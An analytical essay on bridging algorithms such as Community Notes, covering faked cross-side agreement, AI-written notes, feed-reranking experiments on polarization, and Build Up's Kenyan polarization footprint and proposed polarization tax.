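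Thorburn replies that bridging works best where organizers help people to build trust and give them time to deliberate, and where participants share some responsibility for the outcome, for instance because they live in the same town. Participants then write more statements that others can accept, so the algorithm has more of them to find. This is a convincing defence of bridging as a tool for the dialogues that peacebuilders run, but it gives little support to the more ambitious proposal in Puig Larrauri's essay, because strangers on a large platform have none of these advantages.

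### Which divide to bridge

Every bridging system needs a way to represent who disagrees with whom. Community Notes places raters on a single left-right line, which leaves out a second divide that Andreou and Sirivianos found and labelled trust in institutions. To test whether the second dimension reflects a lasting viewpoint or just a note's subject, they estimated raters' positions without notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how the same people rated notes on each topic. For both topics, the second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did.

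Notes about immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost entirely along the left-right line. Notes about the wars in Ukraine and between Israel and Gaza also divide them along a second line, so a platform that looks only for agreement between left and right may miss some of the disagreement about a war.

If X added a second dimension, it would still have to decide how to use it. If it required agreement across both divides, it would publish even fewer notes than now. If agreement across either one were enough, it would publish more, including some that inflame the other divide. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, give a reason to keep a single dimension, which is that with more, the software might bridge differences in tone or sense of humour that have little to do with politics. Andreou and Sirivianos admit that their label for the second dimension is an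 interpretation, and that part of it may reflect region or language.

The choice is more serious in a conflict with several parties, because two of them may agree at the expense of a third. Puig Larrauri's essay describes how posts blaming Syrian refugees for Lebanon's problems spread in the country. Suppose a platform there had learned from users' ratings that the main divide ran between rival Lebanese parties. A post blaming the refugees could win approval from both sides, and the platform would promote it as bridging content. Refugees could prevent this only if enough of them rated posts and the system treated them as a separate group.

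The organizers of the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues avoided this by deciding in advance which three groups had to agree. That takes local knowledge, which peacebuilders have and a global platform usually lacks. Choosing the groups is also a political decision, and a platform that uses bridging has to make it even if it avoids ruling on who is right.

### Faked agreement

Bridging can be manipulated by faking agreement between opposing sides. Puig Larrauri's essay describes "sock puppets", large numbers of centrally controlled accounts that make a cause look popular and get recommender systems to spread it, with examples from Sudan, Libya and the Philippines. Bridging makes this tactic less effective in its usual form, because a thousand fake approvals from one side count for little. The attacker needs accounts that appear to come from different sides. This is plausible, since the essay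 also mentions reports of trolls in Ethiopia posing as members of different ethnic groups to stir up tension between them.

*Gaming Consensus* examines how hard this would be on Community Notes. The system infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so a coordinated group can give its accounts histories that make them look like opponents, and then have them all agree. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with X's public data. They looked at recent notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, and found that fewer than ten extra ratings could push as many as 10.7% of them over the publication threshold. Among all notes below the threshold, the figure was as high as 31.6%. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over it with so few ratings. They estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining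 the accounts.

These numbers describe the core formula on its own. X's full system has several safeguards that the simulation left out:

- It looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires a minimum number of "helpful" ratings from each side, though accounts built to look like opponents would meet this anyway.

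A note that X publishes also attracts more raters, who can vote it down again. As a result of the research, X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings from contributors it asked to rate the note, rather than those who chose to rate it themselves, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't control whom X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

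The flaw is real, but the 10.7% figure is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed on X today. Nobody has published a test of the complete system. People have already tried to manipulate Community Notes, however. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's report on a pro-Conservative influence operation there.

The essay proposes that users should have to earn some trust before they can reach large numbers of strangers. It cites Facebook, which reduced misinformation by using a measure similar to offline reputation to limit how far posts could spread. Having to earn trust would make each fake account more work to set up. But a patient attacker can manufacture trust that depends on past behaviour, and Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter identity checks would shut out genuine contributors. In a conflict, those might include people with good reason to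 hide who they are. Random selection avoids excluding them but needs a large pool of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, close-knit community, which describes many of the places where Build Up works.

### Notes written by AI

In her 2025 introduction, Puig Larrauri warns that AI can weaken deliberation. She approves of uses that keep people involved, such as a UN process in Libya, where AI-assisted summaries helped pressure politicians to acknowledge public opinion. She objects when AI represents constituencies "without human participants", because this erodes the listening and deliberation that democracy and peace depend on. People who deliberate can challenge one another's biases and work out compromises, and she thinks a summary or model of their opinions misses too much of this.

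Community Notes has since become much more automated. X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. By June 2026, a system run by X was writing 52% of the notes shown to users, according to Miller and colleagues. DiResta puts the share at 55% for September, from six accounts. X created the feature to let users make decisions about misinformation, and she argues that it has taken much of that power back.

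Miller and colleagues reply that X's writer has to follow the same rules as any other AI writer, that users' requests and posts determine which posts it considers, and that human raters still decide what appears. They also report that the number of notes published each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, and that 42% of the posts with a published note have only AI-written ones. DiResta accepts that the human check remains, but doubts that outside writers can compete equally with X's. X's system drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 published, which would be expensive for an unpaid outsider.

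X's writer could also make the earlier problems worse. It uses models to predict which posts will get a successful note, and it discards or deletes notes that seem unlikely to win approval. This saves raters' time, but it will tend to keep the writer away from the subjects on which the two sides disagree most, even when a correction would be accurate.

AI note writers also need human reporting. DiResta built one for the American midterm elections and found that many official websites block bots, so it often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker had published the same information. Puig Larrauri worries that AI will weaken the journalism and research it depends on.

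Her warning about deliberation applies only partly to AI-written notes, because people still rate them and writing a two-sentence correction never involved much conversation with the other side. A bridging feed would come closer to what she fears, because it would have to rank most posts by software predictions of what each group would approve. The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues also relied on such predictions, but the participants voted on the final list themselves.

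## Measuring the effect on conflict and charging platforms for it

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri point out in their 2023 essay that a platform can use a bridging score to rank posts, but the score doesn't measure whether the new ranking has made conflict more constructive. People on both sides might approve of every post in their feeds and still dislike each other as much as before. The three therefore want to judge designs by outside measures, such as surveys of how people feel about the other group. Platforms have mostly relied on metrics designed for content moderation, such as counts of hate speech.

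### Experiments on real feeds

Two experiments have since tested whether re-ranking changes how people feel about their opponents. Both used browser extensions to rearrange participants' feeds, so the researchers did not need the platforms' cooperation.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day study of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. A browser extension moved these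 posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder than theirs did. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06), but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts affect people's feelings. Reposts, likes and time on X did not change significantly. The Facebook experiments of 2020 had not found that ranking affects hostility, and this is good evidence that it can. It isn't evidence for bridging, though, because the software demoted hostile posts without using any information about who approved of the others.

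Stray led the second experiment, which tested five rankings, three of them chosen through a competition between research teams. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer between September 2024 and February 2025.

| Ranking | What it did | Reduction in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
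| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that Jigsaw's classifiers rated as compassionate, curious and so on | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
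| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | 0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, equal to roughly two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Trust in other people in general rose, but neither empathy for the other party nor support for partisan violence changed significantly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

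Stray and colleagues conclude that "bridging content" can improve some outcomes for society. That is fair if "bridging" is used broadly, but only the Diverse Approval ranking selected posts for their appeal to both sides, and it did so without user votes. A language model predicted how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and a post needed a score of at least 3 out of 5 for both. The team did not systematically check these predictions. The estimated effect of Diverse Approval was in the right direction, but the experiment can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Diverse Approval also significantly reduced time spent on X, while the other rankings appeared to increase it.

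Neither experiment shows that ranking a feed by cross-group approval reduces hostility. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changes its ranking and therefore its incentives, a prediction also made in the 2023 essay. Their experiment could not test this.

### The polarization footprint

These experiments compare ways of ranking posts. To compare platforms, Build Up has developed the polarization footprint, a composite score for how much affective polarization is present on each one. Puig Larrauri designed it with Luke Thorburn, Caleb Gichuhi and Allan Cheboi. Build Up's *Polarization Footprint Method* (2025) divides it into three parts:

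- Attitude polarization is the percentage of posts and comments that stereotype, dehumanize or vilify a group, treat a person as interchangeable with their group, or call for violence.
- Norm polarization is the percentage of threads containing such language in which nobody challenges it.
- Interaction polarization is the extent to which a platform's users are split into audiences that see different accounts.

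Build Up tried the method in Kenya in 2025. It advertised on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 5,000 participants, 1,000 per platform, with quotas for age, gender and province. Participants answered a survey and installed an Android app that collected the first 100 posts in their feed and up to 100 comments on each post. Build Up paid each participant 1,000 Kenyan shillings.

Local peacebuilders then labelled 9,773 randomly chosen posts and comments. At least three people read each one, and if any of them considered it polarizing, all eight annotators labelled it. The majority decided, and ties went to the milder label. Under the guidelines, a claim that one tribe is smarter than all the others is definitely polarizing, a claim that it is smart is potentially polarizing, and a claim that its members are great dancers is neither. Both polarizing labels count towards the score.

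For norm polarization, a classifier trained on these labels found more threads with hostile language, and two experts checked a sample from each platform for challenges to that language. A request to calm down counts as a challenge, but a reply that insults another group doesn't. The annotators read only text, so they missed anything said in a video. Build Up therefore presents its figures as minimums, but the omission probably favours TikTok and YouTube in the comparison.

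Interaction polarization is harder to measure. Build Up takes the 100 accounts that appeared in the most participants' feeds and calculates their total correlation, which is higher when knowing that someone saw one account makes it easier to predict which others they saw. It is the sum of the accounts' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Here is an example with just two accounts, A and B, each of which appears in half of all feeds:

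| Who sees what | Separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quarters see both, only A, only B, or neither | 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Half see only A and half see only B | 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, knowing that someone sees A doesn't help predict whether they see B. In the second row, the accounts have completely separate audiences, so someone who sees A does not see B.

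With 100 accounts there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, and Build Up had only about 1,000 participants per platform. Simply counting the combinations that occur would greatly exaggerate the separation. If 100 unrelated accounts each appeared in 10% of 1,000 feeds, counting would give a score of about 37 bits, when the true value is zero. Build Up does not explain in its method document how it dealt with this problem, so its interaction scores warrant caution.

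Finally, Build Up ranks the platforms on each part, with 1 for the least polarized, and adds up the three ranks.

### What the Kenyan pilot found

Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals for attitude polarization only:

| Platform | Attitude (%) | Norm (%) | Interaction | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52 (0.28–0.95) | 74.58 | 26.90 | 6 |
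| Instagram | 0.36 (0.17–0.73) | 77.66 | 31.64 | 7 |
| TikTok | 0.53 (0.29–0.97) | 73.60 | 35.04 | 8 |
| YouTube | 0.62 (0.35–1.08) | 66.04 | 48.94 | 9 |
| X | 3.83 (3.07–4.78) | 83.02 | 62.48 | 15 |

X did worst on all three parts, and its attitude score is far above the others. The order of the other four platforms is much less certain, because each one's attitude score comes from only about 7 to 12 hostile posts or comments out of roughly 2,000 labelled items. If the annotators had found four fewer on TikTok, it would have come first overall.

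Another reason for caution is that Facebook's footprint didn't match the survey results. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people of their own and other parties, ethnic groups and religions. Facebook had the lowest footprint, but its users and those of X showed more affective polarization than users of the other platforms. Build Up acknowledges the mismatch and plans to look into it. Facebook may attract people who are already more hostile. In that case, the footprint would be a poor guide to how hostile a platform's users are, and the pilot doesn't show that the footprint measures a platform's effect on them either.

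### The case for a tax

The footprint grew out of Puig Larrauri's 2023 proposal to tax polarization. According to Ashoka, she and Gemma Galdon Clavell of the organization Eticas won an Omidyar Network prize for their work on the idea, and the prize led to the project.

Puig Larrauri argues that polarization is a negative externality, a harm that an activity imposes on people who did not choose it. Platforms keep the revenue from engagement while society suffers from the divisions, so she wants governments to tax polarization as they tax carbon. In her article for ICTworks, she distinguishes this tax from fines for failing to remove particular posts. The tax would depend on the overall pattern of what people see and how they interact, so officials would not have to rule on individual posts.

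Puig Larrauri conceded that taxing platforms on a direct measure of polarization might not be viable, because polarization is hard to define and measure. She also considered taxing things that contribute to it, such as very large databases of personal data, but acknowledged that personalized recommendations have benefits. She therefore proposed more research on taxing these contributors and a pilot of the footprint. Build Up has since carried out the pilot in Kenya.

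Banim, writing for Build Up with Puig Larrauri's guidance, describes how a European version of the tax could work. Researchers would measure the footprint in each participating EU country, and each platform would pay according to its score and its number of users there. Banim compares the tax to those on alcohol and tobacco, which apply whether or not the harm is an accidental side effect.

The formula would need more work. Banim describes the footprint as the sum of the three scores, whereas the Kenyan pilot added ranks. Ranks are useless for setting a tax because the five platforms' totals always add up to 45, so if every platform halved its hostile language, none would pay less. Adding the raw scores is hardly better. Halving hostile language on X in Kenya would reduce X's total by just over 1%, because the other two scores are so much larger.

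With a better formula, a tax could give platforms a reason to adopt bridging. Suppose a platform pays €20 million a year in proportion to its footprint, and switching to bridging would cost it €5 million in advertising. If bridging cut its footprint by 30%, the platform would save €6 million in tax and come out €1 million ahead. A 10% cut would save only €2 million, so the platform would keep its old ranking. It could also choose any other method that lowered its footprint score more cheaply. Results from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggest that demoting toxic posts would probably work better for this than Diverse Approval.

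An alternative is to tax advertising revenue, which doesn't require measuring polarization. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose a flat 50% tax on companies' digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, according to MIT Sloan. This tax would be much easier to calculate, but a platform that made its feed less divisive without losing revenue would pay as much as before.

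### The Digital Services Act

The footprint could be used under an existing EU law, the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess each year the risks their design creates, including risks to civic discourse, elections and public security, and to reduce them. Banim suggests that auditors and researchers could use the footprint to check these assessments, and that the European Commission could consider it when deciding how serious a breach is and how large a fine to impose.

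Banim doubts that this will be enough. The first published audits lacked detail, and researchers have struggled to get data from platforms. Tech Policy Press' *To curb online harm to children tax amplification* makes a criticism closer to Puig Larrauri's, that the Act restricts what platforms do without making it less profitable.

The Act also lets the Commission charge large platforms an annual supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Banim thinks the system for collecting it could support a polarization tax. But Meta and TikTok have won a court case over how the Commission calculates the fee, and the US government has threatened tariffs in response to existing European taxes on digital companies. Banim hopes a tax based on harm would attract broader support than one based on revenue.

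### Problems with taxing the footprint

A platform can contain a lot of hostile language without its ranking being the cause. X's users may be more interested in politics, or more hostile to begin with. Build Up tells readers that on X "you are most likely to become polarized", an effect the pilot did not measure. Banim's comparison with alcohol and tobacco addresses whether companies intend the harm, but not whether they cause it. Under Banim's formula, a platform would pay more per user in a country that was already bitterly divided, and might respond by restricting political discussion there. A fairer tax would be based on the difference between what the ranking shows people and what they would see in a chronological feed, the comparison Milli and colleagues made on Twitter.

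Interaction polarization also fits awkwardly with the 2023 essay, which doubts that filter bubbles drive polarization. Build Up gives it the same weight as hostile language, and in Kenya the order of every platform except X depended on it, because Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all scored five points on the other two parts. Build Up argues that hostility grows when groups stop talking to each other. That is compatible with the essay, which accepts that ties across a divide help to prevent escalation. But the case for including interaction polarization in a tax is weak. Separate audiences may only reflect different languages or hobbies, and a platform could score zero by showing everyone the same 100 accounts. A bridging feed might not improve the score, since it can show each group different posts from its own side.

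The essay also accepts imperfect metrics only if platforms do not optimize hard for them, and a tax would give companies a strong reason to do so. Norm polarization would be especially easy to manipulate. One challenge is enough to keep a thread from counting as polarized, so a platform could have software post a polite objection under every hostile comment. It could also use Build Up's freely available classifier to find and demote the language that annotators penalize, while coded insults and fearful rumours continued to spread.

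Banim accepts that not everything that matters can be counted, but doesn't directly answer this objection. The method is partly protected because researchers recruit the participants themselves and people label a fresh random sample. Researchers could also repeat the survey, keeping it out of the tax calculation, to see whether hostility falls along with the score. Some of Banim's other suggestions would attach weaker incentives to the footprint than a tax would, such as publishing it as a consumer label, like those for nutrition or energy efficiency, or having public bodies use high-scoring platforms less.
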